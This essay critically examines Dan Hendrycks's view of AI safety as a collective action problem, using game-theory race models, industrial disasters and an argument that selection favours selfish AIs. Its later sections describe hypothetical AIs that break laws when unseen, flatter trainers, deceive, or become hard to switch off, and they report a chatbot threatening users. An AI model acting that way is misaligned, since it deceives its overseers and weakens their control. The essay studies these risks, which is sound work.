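# Dan Hendrycks on AI Safety as a Collective Action Problem

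## The claim, and what a collective action problem is

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, argues that competition pushes AI developers and states to take risks they would not take if they decided jointly. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, and created MMLU, a leading test of language models. He made part of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper for a wide audience, and gave a fuller version in his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), mainly in chapter 7.

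As a chain of premises, the claim runs as follows:

1. Making an AI system safe costs its developer time or money.
2. A rival that skips some of this work moves faster or more cheaply, and gains customers, investment or military power at the expense of those who do the work.
3. If an unsafe system causes a catastrophe, the harm falls on everyone, careful developers included, while the gain from skipping goes to the developer that skipped.
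4. So even a developer that would like everyone to slow down cuts its own safety work to keep its place.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, which Hendrycks illustrates with two companies. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and took on a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Many of its safety-minded staff later left to found Anthropic, which also became convinced that it had to sell products. Hendrycks grants that many people at both firms care about safety, but holds that such values cannot withstand the competitive pressure. Two company histories are not enough to support that claim. The step also assumes that skipping safety is profitable, which is not obvious, since customers have reasons to avoid unreliable products. In the 2023 paper Hendrycks concedes that some economic incentives favour safer models, but thinks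 the desire for performance outweighs them.

In Hendrycks's view, a failure to coordinate and stop AI races is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In an AI race, rival companies or states speed up building and deploying AI at the expense of safety. If the premises above are true, races add risk. Ranking races above the other dangers in the same book, such as terrorists with AI-designed viruses, also requires judging how likely each one is.

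### Trees, prisoners and free riders

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party's best individual choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them. One of Hendrycks's examples is the Rockefeller forest of northern California, where the trees average more than 350 feet. The only benefit of that height is to stay out of the neighbours' shade, and it takes resources to grow and makes a tree more likely to break. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same light for much less growth. But a tree that stopped at 150 feet on its own would be shaded by the others, so the whole forest stays tall. Hendrycks finds the same structure in long working hours and military budgets, where people and states spend a lot of time or money trying to get ahead of their rivals and end up roughly where they started.

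The simplest model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players. Police have caught Alice and Bob breaking into a house and hold them in separate cells. The evidence is good enough for trespassing, which means a year in jail, but a burglary charge needs a confession. If only one of them confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. If both confess, each serves three. Keeping silent counts as cooperating (with the partner, that is, and not with the police), and confessing counts as defecting. The payoffs are years in jail with a minus sign, Alice's first:

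| | Bob keeps silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice keeps silent** | −1, −1 | −8, 0 |
| **Alice confesses** | 0, −8 | −3, −3 |

Alice cannot know what Bob will do, but confessing saves her one year if he keeps silent and five if he confesses. Confessing, or defecting, is therefore her dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other player does. Bob is in the same position, so both confess and serve three years, although each would have served only one if both had kept silent. Neither has made a mistake, so cleverer prisoners would do no better. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice. If Alice alone switched to silence, she would serve eight years instead of three.

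The prisoner's dilemma can also describe two AI developers, with careful testing in place of silence and early release in place of confession. The result holds for self-interested players who meet once. If they expect to meet again and do not know which meeting will be the last, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile.

With more players the temptation is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit, such as lower risk, without paying one's part of its cost. Hendrycks writes *b* for the benefit each party receives when everyone else contributes and *c* for the personal cost of contributing:

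| | Everyone else contributes | Everyone else free rides | Some contribute, others free ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You contribute** | b − c | −c | less than b − c |
| **You free ride** | b | 0 | less than b |

For a developer, *c* is the time and money that safety work takes, and *b* is the benefit it gets from a world in which AI causes no disaster. Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 3. If all the others are careful, a developer gets 7 by being careful too and 10 by skipping the work. If all the others are careless, it gets −3 by being careful and 0 by skipping the work. Skipping the work leaves it 3 better off in both cases, so everyone skips it and gets 0, although each would get 7 if all were careful.

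This depends on *b* staying the same whatever the one developer does. Hendrycks defends the assumption for cases where a single contribution is small, so it fits a voter in a national election better than it fits one of the few companies at the front of AI development. If *n* developers' efforts count equally, each one's safety work adds *b/n* to everyone's share, including its own, and a developer benefits from free riding only if *c* is larger than *b/n*. With the numbers above, four developers would still free ride, since a quarter of 10 is less than 3, but three would not, since a third of 10 is more than 3. A bigger catastrophe also means a bigger *b*, which gives even a selfish developer more reason to take care. The dilemma returns if developers doubt the danger or want to win badly enough, but then the argument depends on beliefs and ambitions that the table leaves out.

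Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum make a similar distinction in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In their view, AI races are not necessarily dangerous and might even bring beneficial AI sooner, but they become dangerous when a developer's interest in speed diverges from the collective interest in safety. Whether these interests diverge depends on the facts of the particular race.

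### Why making each AI safe would not be enough

Hendrycks divides the risks into two sets, a division he calls crude. The first comes from competition between people: companies that cut corners to keep up, and states that adopt hazardous military AI because their adversaries might. The second comes from AIs interacting with each other under less and less human oversight. They could come into conflict and use threats to extort one another. They could also cooperate in ways that harm outsiders, by favouring their own kind or building reputations for ruthlessness. Competition among them could also select for selfish behaviour, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an AI's influence to the detriment of humans, whether or not the AI intends it.

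Much technical safety research aims to make an individual AI system do what its operators want. Hendrycks argues that even if this research succeeded completely, a loyal AI would take on its owner's strategic position along with its owner's goals. If logging companies are destroying a forest that all of them depend on, and each hands its decisions to an obedient AI, the AIs face the same incentives as the companies did and probably still destroy the forest. Two military systems that faithfully defend their own countries could still escalate a false alarm into a war. This seems right as far as it goes, because an AI's loyalty to one party doesn't remove the dilemma between the parties, and may make defection more efficient.

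He adds that even agents who share all their goals can fail, as drivers do in a traffic jam, where everyone wants to move and nobody can start until the car in front does. This is a milder problem. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute review finds collective action easier when interests converge than when they diverge. Drivers in a jam would follow a signal that got them all moving, but a developer in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have a reason to ignore one.

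The 2023 paper adds a different reason, about developers who do not bother with safety at all. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build AIs that are altruistic towards humans, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. A technical solution would then protect people only if nearly everyone adopted it, including those who could gain by leaving it out.

### The precedents: cars, aircraft, a pesticide plant and chatbots

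Hendrycks uses three industrial disasters to show that competition has eroded safety before. The first is the Ford Pinto. In the 1960s imported cars were taking a growing share of American sales, and Ford planned to design and build a new model in only 25 months. The Pinto reached customers ahead of schedule with its fuel tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision from behind. People burned to death, and a jury held Ford liable. Safety and speed conflicted at one point. According to the textbook chapter *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* (2006), a federal fuel-spill standard first proposed in 1968 could have delayed the car's release.

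The usual story is harsher and comes largely from Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977). The magazine reported that Ford waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because its internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, showed they would be unprofitable. Later writers have disputed much of this. According to Fortune's summary of his case in *A radical look at auto safety* (2015), Malcolm Gladwell argued that Ford engineered the Pinto no differently from the Chevrolet Vega, the Toyota Corolla or the Volkswagen Beetle, and that its safety record was similar.

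The figures mostly support Gladwell. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics paper, draws on work by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, who cited a rate of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million Pintos on the road. The rate was 7.3 for all small cars and 6.8 for all vehicles. But in fatal rear-end accidents with fire between 1975 and 1980, the Pinto's rate was about 22 percent above that of comparable cars. Schwartz warned against reading much into this, since including the Beetle, which had no tank at the back, made the Pinto look worse, while including the modified Pintos that Ford built after 1977 made it look better.

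If the Pinto was no more dangerous than other small cars, that does not quite refute Hendrycks. Their safety records would look alike if every maker was skimping on fuel tanks in a race to the bottom, but also if cheap small cars in those years were simply dangerous, so comparing them cannot settle the question. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, raise a more awkward difficulty. From original documents and interviews, they concluded that nobody at Ford ever made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. The Pinto came out of the routine work of separate departments, within an industry and a regulatory system that treated such risks as normal. A model in which a player weighs two options and picks defection describes this process poorly.

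The Boeing 737 MAX is a better case. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Hendrycks attributes them to Boeing's hurry to match Airbus, which led the company to introduce a new flight-control system with inadequate testing and pilot training. Congressional investigators also found this pressure. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* quotes Rick Larsen, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, on the countdown clocks that senior managers put up in conference rooms to keep staff on schedule.

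Competition was only part of the investigators' explanation. Production pressure was one of five main factors in their report, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The others were faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among those who represented the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* objects that the committee based its finding about Airbus partly on a newspaper article. Competition probably contributed, but a regulator that was doing its job might have stopped the aircraft anyway.

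This disaster also does not fully fit the model. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reported that the crashes killed passengers and crew, led to the grounding of Boeing's best-selling jet, and cost the company billions of dollars. Airbus did not share the damage. The case therefore supports the premise that rivals under pressure cut corners, but gives little support to the premise that the harm falls on every competitor alike.

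In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people and injuring up to half a million. Hendrycks himself writes that the company had been saving on maintenance and training as profits fell, and that many observers put this down to competitive pressure. Falling profits illustrate competitive pressure less clearly than the rush to match Airbus does, because even a company with no rivals may cut maintenance when demand is weak.

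Some of the evidence from AI itself is a gradual change in how the systems work. In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks contrasts Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems. Deep Blue used explicit rules that people could inspect, while the later systems learn for themselves and can surprise their makers with their abilities. He blames competition for the loss of transparency, but the newer methods also worked far better, so researchers would have had reason to adopt them even without rivals.

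The chatbot launches of early 2023 are a more direct example. According to Hendrycks, some companies had held back their chatbots because they feared spreading harmful misinformation. Others released theirs and won attention and investment, which pushed the cautious companies to hurry. He interprets the first releases as a switch from cooperating to defecting. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine that February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced, "A race starts today". Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. Within weeks, the company's chatbot had generated threats to harm users.

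This is better evidence of competitive pressure than anything in the Pinto story because the executives describe the motive in their own words. It is weaker evidence about how companies would handle catastrophic risks, because Schillace was talking about faults that a company could fix after release. A company willing to risk those faults may still hold back when it believes a mistake could be permanent.

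## Game-theory models of why rivals cut safety

Hendrycks uses an auction to model races between companies and a security dilemma to model races between states. He uses both to try to explain how rivals come to accept dangers that none of them wants, including their own extinction.

### The attrition model and the 33% figure

In the attrition model, companies compete for a prize by bidding risk instead of money. Each company's bid is the probability of catastrophe it will tolerate. The highest bidder wins the whole prize unless the catastrophe happens. Hendrycks compares this to Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The auction is also "all-pay", which means that every company bears the risk it bid, even if it loses, because it cannot undo a risk it has already taken.

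If there are two companies and both understand the state of the race, competition leads them to accept a loss of one-third in expected value. For a prize worth X, each will run a 33% risk of an outcome worth −X. Hendrycks adds that market pressure may make companies behave as though they valued winning almost as highly as survival. In that case, he writes, this "toy model" suggests that they would run a 33% risk of existential catastrophe. Three such races in a row, each with an independent 33% risk, would end in catastrophe 70% of the time.

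Hendrycks cites three works but does not derive the figure. The model comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith's 1974 paper on animal conflicts. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also traces the "war of attrition" to that paper. Hendrycks cites *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2007), by Noam Nisan and colleagues, for the loss of one-third, and Allan Dafoe's 2022 handbook chapter on AI governance for the 33% risk.

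A simple calculation gives the same number, though it is only a reconstruction and may differ from the reasoning in those works. Suppose two equal companies each have an even chance of winning, and p is the risk of catastrophe. With probability 1 − p there is no catastrophe, and a company can expect half the prize. With probability p it loses X. Racing stops being worthwhile when the two cancel:

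(1 − p) × X/2 − p × X = 0, so p = 1/3

The answer depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If it is k times as bad as the prize is good, the same steps give p = 1/(1 + 2k), which is about 5% for k = 10 and 0.5% for k = 100. The 33% figure assumes k = 1, which is hard to accept for human extinction. A company that loses a race may go bankrupt, but its staff and owners are still alive and can work elsewhere. Even a 5% risk of killing everyone would be terrible, so the smaller number does not make the race safe.

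More seriously, the calculation gives a company that drops out a payoff of zero, as if it escaped the catastrophe. A driver who swerves avoids the crash, but an AI catastrophe could kill people whose company left the race years earlier. If the rival carries on at the same risk, dropping out is worth −pkX and staying in is worth (1 − p)X/2 − pkX. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so staying in is better at any risk below 100%.

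*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same "cancellation effect" in races to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so no player is deterred, however large the risk is. But in the calculation above, it cancels only because the rival carries on either way. If one company's exit let the other slow down and test properly, leaving would lower the risk, and a company might leave well before 33%.

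### The security dilemma, flash wars and an autonomous economy

For states, Hendrycks uses the security dilemma, citing a 1950 article by John Herz. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive build-up makes others less secure, so they build up too. For example, one of two countries at peace notices that the other has better weapons and catches up. The other responds, and both end up in more danger although neither wanted a war. Hendrycks's main example is the Cold War nuclear arms race. With AI, militaries face pressure to automate, because one that waits for human decisions may be too slow against one that does not.

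In the military case, Hendrycks fears a "flash war". If several countries let AI systems retaliate without human approval, one system could mistake something harmless for an attack and respond. The systems of the countries it targeted would respond in turn, and the war could escalate faster than people could stop it. He compares this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs amplified ordinary market movements and a trillion dollars of share value vanished in minutes. A country might not recover from a flash war as quickly as the stock market did from the crash.

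In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, may have prevented an accidental war when he judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it on. Hendrycks doubts that keeping people in the loop would always be enough, because if an AI tells soldiers to retaliate, everyone's safety depends on the soldiers disobeying. The danger is real, but a state that starts a war by mistake also suffers in it, so it has a selfish reason to keep a check on its machines. It would be most tempted to give up that check if it feared that an enemy's first strike could leave it unable to respond.

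Hendrycks fears that competition between companies could lead to an autonomous economy that people can no longer steer. Each company chooses between keeping its human workers, which he treats as contributing, and replacing them with AIs, which he treats as free riding. A company that refuses to automate cannot compete, like a clothing maker that still uses hand looms. Automation becomes harder to reverse with each round, because businesses come to depend on the AIs.

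Free riding describes an arms race better than it describes automation. Redwoods gain nothing from extra height once they all have it, but automation makes goods cheaper even when every company automates. Many owners and customers might therefore prefer an automated economy to the present one, at least until they lost control of it.

Hendrycks also gives a numerical example about war, in which military leaders might estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AIs, while holding back means a 99% chance of defeat. He thinks rational leaders may then accept a 10% chance of human extinction. Whether they should depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. If building the weapons removes the risk of defeat, the comparison is between 0.10 × extinction and 0.99 × defeat, so building is better only if extinction is less than 9.9 times as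 bad. If building gives them only even odds in the war, the limit falls to 5.4 times. A dictator who expects to die after a defeat might accept that risk, but most citizens would survive a defeat and so have less reason to accept it.

Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, faced a similar choice in 1942, when physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, quotes Compton's first reaction: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Compton later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million.

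### When the racers share the catastrophe

Compton's reaction points to the main objection to Hendrycks's argument. A developer that rushes and causes extinction dies with everyone else, so even an entirely selfish developer may do better not to rush. In that case, the race would not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

An invented example shows the difference. Two developers compete for a prize worth 10, and each chooses whether to rush. If both rush or neither does, they split the prize. If only one rushes, that developer takes it all. If either rushes, both suffer an expected loss of R from a possible catastrophe, and R is the same whether one or both rush.

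| Your choice | Rival's choice | Your payoff | If R = 2 | If R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rush | Careful | 10 − R | 8 | 0 |
| Careful | Rush | −R | −2 | −10 |
| Rush | Rush | 5 − R | 3 | −5 |

When R is 2, a developer does better by rushing whether its rival is careful (8 against 5) or rushes (3 against −2). Both therefore rush and get 3, although both would get 5 by being careful, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When R is 10, a developer does better by being careful if its rival is careful (5 against 0) and by rushing if its rival rushes (−5 against −10). This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. The game changes from one type to the other at R = 5.

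*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same conclusion with probabilities. If neither side builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side either wins or dooms both sides by losing control of its AI. Building alone is attractive only if the chance of doom is below W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. The game becomes a stag hunt at a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% chance if doom is 99 times as bad.

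In a stag hunt, both sides taking care is a Nash equilibrium, so an agreement could last without punishments as long as each side was sure the other would take care too. But both sides rushing is also an equilibrium. The essay quotes Hunter Ash, a sceptic of such agreements, who points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If a rival builds it in secret and keeps control of it, it is too late to retaliate. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

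A greater shared danger makes cooperation easier, provided that both developers recognise it, because each needs less confidence that the other will be careful. In the example above, care is the better choice if the chance that the rival is also careful exceeds 5/R. That threshold is 83% when R is 6, 50% when R is 10 and 10% when R is 50.

Some AI company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. This is weak evidence of a stag hunt, because players in a Prisoner's Dilemma also prefer a joint pause to a joint race but, unlike stag hunt players, would keep racing if the others paused.

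Hendrycks writes that a destructive AI arms race benefits nobody, so it would be rational for all sides to take steps to cooperate. That sounds more like a stag hunt than a game where, as he claims, free riding is each nation's best strategy.

One reply to the objection is that developers may underestimate R. If R is 10 but both believe it is 2, both will rush and end up with −5. Even if only one underestimates it, both may rush, because a developer that knows the true figure will still rush if it expects its rival to. Hendrycks thinks that races may even select for competitors who underestimate the risk, much as newcomers to all-pay auctions often overbid.

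The history of the bomb supports this worry. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" to think anyone could show that the risk was just below three in a million, because the physicists' real uncertainty was about whether they had the right model. Designers of an early hydrogen bomb assumed lithium-7 was almost inert, and the explosion was two and a half times as large as they had calculated.

Developers may also know about a danger and discount it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The R in the table is only the loss the developer itself expects to suffer. Mass unemployment, or an attack that killed a million people, could be a disaster for society and still do little harm to an AI company. The objection is therefore strong for extinction, which would kill the developers too,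 but much weaker for the lesser catastrophes on Hendrycks's list.

Leaders may also value the prize more highly than their companies or countries do. A commenter on the philosophy teacher's essay says that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever.

A less obvious reply comes from Polborn's model. The table allows only one big choice, but real developers can cut safety a little at a time. Suppose a small shortcut adds just 0.1 to the shared expected loss and gives whoever takes it the whole prize. A developer that takes it gains 5 and loses 0.1, so one does and the other copies. They are then level again and have the same reason to take the next shortcut. After a hundred shortcuts, R is 10 and both have −5, an outcome neither would have chosen in one step. Polborn shows that if a small technical lead is decisive enough,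 competitors end up with the loosest possible restrictions even when they value winning far less than survival. But if a small lead wins only a few more customers, it may not be worth the extra risk.

In the table, a second reckless developer adds nothing to the danger. The objection becomes stronger if each one adds its own loss of R. Two developers who both rushed would then each get 5 − 2R. When R is 10, that is −15, compared with −10 for staying careful while the rival rushes. Care would be the best choice whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma. The model's result therefore depends heavily on whether the danger comes from the first powerful system or from every careless one.

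Other critics doubt that racing brings much benefit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing may overestimate its rewards, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine two assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence: that it would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, partly because they raise the risk of a great-power war. This is plausible, since a state that expects permanent domination has less to lose by attacking early. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that the companies are going as fast as they can, but denies that speed clearly serves even their own interests. On this view, executives' announcements of a race are evidence of what companies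 believe, but the companies could be wrong about what they stand to gain.

### Other formal models of the race

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. The danger rises with the number of teams and with their enmity, which is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. Both effects are greater when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information can also increase the danger, because a team that learns it is only just behind gains a reason to cut corners.

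The attrition model does not include enmity, and the loser gets nothing. A team that thought its rival's safe AI was as good as its own would have no reason to race. Some of the pressure Hendrycks describes therefore depends on how much rivals distrust each other's aims.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

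They also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is the cancellation effect again, and it could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it.

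The same model gives some support to the stag hunt view. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, that commitment would only make the firm easier to exploit.

Polborn's own 2025 paper reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In that model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and the danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Any stricter player can relax to that level without adding to the danger, so everyone ends up at the same level, and the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can last. A single developer would be safer than two, but adding more competitors after the second reduces recklessness, because a small advantage is less likely to decide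 who wins. The temptation to loosen is proportional to (N − 1)/N² for N players, which is 0.25 for two, 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten. Two rivals are the worst case if the prize is small compared with the loss.

In the 2026 paper, firms shift resources from safety to speed as more of them divide a fixed pool, while in the 2025 paper the only downside of restrictions is that they weaken a competitor in the contest. The 2026 model seems closer to AI companies, which have to divide their computing power and researchers between safety and speed. But game theory alone does not establish that more competitors mean more risk, because that conclusion follows from how a model describes the industry.

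Fudenberg and Koh return to the war of attrition by adding time. In their model, two firms advance their technology until each chooses to stop for good, and the danger lasts until both have stopped. A firm that drops out therefore remains exposed to the danger, unlike in the reconstruction of Hendrycks's 33%. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race has a limit, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to follow. Competition can still take them well past the point where a single firm would stop. With one set of values from their examples, two firms tolerate a disaster rate up to 2.7 times as high when better technology wins market share as when it does not.

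The limit can disappear when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If firms detect a stop quickly enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, though later than it would if they could observe each other perfectly.

Trust has a similar effect when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. In a simplified version of the model with constant danger, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low. With moderate trust, the firms might stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

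## The argument that natural selection favours selfish AIs

Game theory explains why developers might cut safety work. In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks extends the argument from the developers to the AIs they build. Companies, armies and customers keep and copy some systems and drop others, and after enough rounds the surviving systems may have traits that nobody chose. The argument has four steps:

1. AIs differ from one another, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so natural selection applies to them.
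2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits over altruistic ones.
3. Competition weakens people's control over which AIs spread.
4. So the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish.

If the selection argument works, it strengthens the race argument where the stag hunt objection weakens it most. That objection relies on developers recognising a shared danger and holding back. Selection does not require anyone to misjudge the danger, because it can spread a harmful trait that nobody has noticed. According to *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the first chapter of Hendrycks's textbook, selection would also make the AIs themselves the winners of the race, rather than any company or country.

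### Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation

Hendrycks starts from generalized Darwinism, the view that natural selection operates wherever there is variation, retention and differential fitness, in biology or outside it. These conditions come from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Variation means that individuals have different traits. Retention means that later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, though they need not be exact copies. Differential fitness, Hendrycks's term for the third condition, means that some variants spread faster than others. "Fitness" here refers only to spreading, not to strength or quality.

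AIs seem to meet all three conditions. Companies and armies adapt models to different jobs, which produces variation. Developers build on their older models and imitate their rivals'. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Customers adopt some models far more widely than others.

This is hard to deny, but it establishes only that some traits will spread, not which ones. Hendrycks lists songs, languages, legal systems and car designs as other things that meet the conditions. He adds that many of them pose no comparable threat because they are not agents or cannot exist without people.

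The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price derived in the 1970s, makes this more exact:

Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is some trait, z̄ is its average in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. An individual's relative fitness, ω, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(ω, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission term, E_w(Δz), is the average difference in the trait between an individual and its copies, weighted by the number of copies each individual leaves.

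Take an invented case in which 10% of AIs cut corners on safety, and people copy these 1.2 times as often as the rest. Let z be 1 for a corner-cutting AI and 0 for a careful one, so that z̄ starts at 0.10. The average copying rate is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02, which gives each corner-cutter a relative fitness of 1.2/1.02, or about 1.176. The covariance is then

0.10 × 1.176 − 0.10 = 0.0176

If every copy is exact, the transmission term is zero, and the share of corner-cutters rises from 10% to 11.8% in one generation. Each further generation multiplies the ratio of corner-cutters to careful AIs by 1.2. After twenty generations, the ratio has risen from 1:9 to about 4.3:1, and corner-cutters make up about 81% of all AIs.

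Now suppose developers retrain the models between generations, turning a fraction m of the corner-cutters' copies into careful AIs. The transmission term becomes −0.1176 × m, which cancels the covariance when m is 0.15. If retraining corrects more than 15% of the copies in the first generation, the corner-cutters' share falls. If it corrects only 10% in every generation, their share climbs to 40% and stays there. To get rid of them altogether, developers would have to correct at least one copy in six in every generation.

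A small advantage in copying can therefore transform a population, but only if it outweighs the transmission term. That term could be large for AIs because developers deliberately change their models between versions, whereas parents in the wild cannot redesign their offspring. The equation would work equally well for a safe trait that people copied more often. As the textbook acknowledges, it does not explain why a trait leads to more copies.

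Natural selection acts over generations, so it works faster when generations are shorter. Twenty generations would take two decades if each were a yearly model release, but less than a day if AIs copied and modified themselves every hour. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, and thinks more varied AIs and fiercer competition would speed up the change further.

He also applies selection to the developers, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's moves into commerce as examples. But he concedes in the textbook that this process "is not based on actual selection events". The safety-minded researchers changed course because they expected to lose, before any rival had eliminated them. The game theory already covers strategic choices like this. Unlike selection, such choices depend on foresight, and people who can foresee losing customers can also foresee a disaster or a new law. The evolutionary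 argument adds something new only where people or other AIs actually copy some AIs more than others.

### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks takes his meaning of "selfish" from Richard Dawkins, who described evolution as a competition between genes and treated organisms as their vehicles. Hendrycks replaces genes with any kind of information, so selfish behaviour is whatever spreads an individual's information at the expense of others. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke does this to get inside the animal, without any malice towards the ant.

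The textbook illustrates why altruism tends to lose with an imaginary population of foxes that share all their food. In a famine, one fox steals from the common store and feeds her own young, who survive while others starve. If her young inherit the habit, thieves make up more of the next generation. When food is plentiful, theft brings little advantage and the group may punish it, so the pressure towards selfishness depends on how hard it is to survive.

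Altruism evolves in nature, but Hendrycks doubts that its usual causes would protect people. Animals help others that can return the favour, but people may have little to offer much more capable AIs. Animals also help their relatives, but AIs would be more closely "related" to one another than to humans. Cooperative groups can outcompete other groups, but a group of AIs might do better without slow human members. He also considers the hope that more intelligent AIs would discover moral truths and act on them. This would protect people only if such truths exist and favour humans, and if the AIs choose to follow them.

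The problem with the argument is that Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" so broadly. An AI that automates a job and leaves people unemployed counts as selfish, even if it doesn't know what a human is. So does one that helps engineers build a more capable successor that is harder to understand, or one so charming that its users would object to switching it off. Selection almost certainly favours AIs that are selfish in this broad sense, because companies buy automation partly to save on labour. But doing a clerk's work does not make an AI more likely to lie to its owner or seize power.

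Hendrycks says in an appendix that selfishness need not involve collusion, power-seeking or self-preservation. An agent that hoards resources may spread less than one that shares them with its offspring, and an agent may spread its information by dying to save its relatives. So the step from AIs displacing workers to AIs deceiving and overpowering people needs a separate argument.

Hendrycks gives several examples of how selection could favour selfish AIs. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will sometimes do better. People train AIs by rewarding answers they believe are true, which can favour flattery over accuracy when the trainers are mistaken. An AI that is tied into a company's daily operations is also more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off.

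The example about the law works only where the offence is profitable and stays hidden, since an owner whose AI is caught may face fines and lose customers. Flattery also depends on users who cannot tell that the answer is wrong. The example of the AI that is hard to switch off shows that people can become dependent on an AI, but not that the AI has a drive to preserve itself. People would hesitate to shut down a system that runs a power grid even if it did nothing to discourage them. The argument still supports the narrower claim that selection can favour harmful traits that buyers do not notice or do not mind, which is worrying because skilled deception is hard to notice.

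### The domestication objection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating, and many breeds became meek and obedient, which is close to the opposite of selfish. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. AIs are also domesticated by that test, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw.

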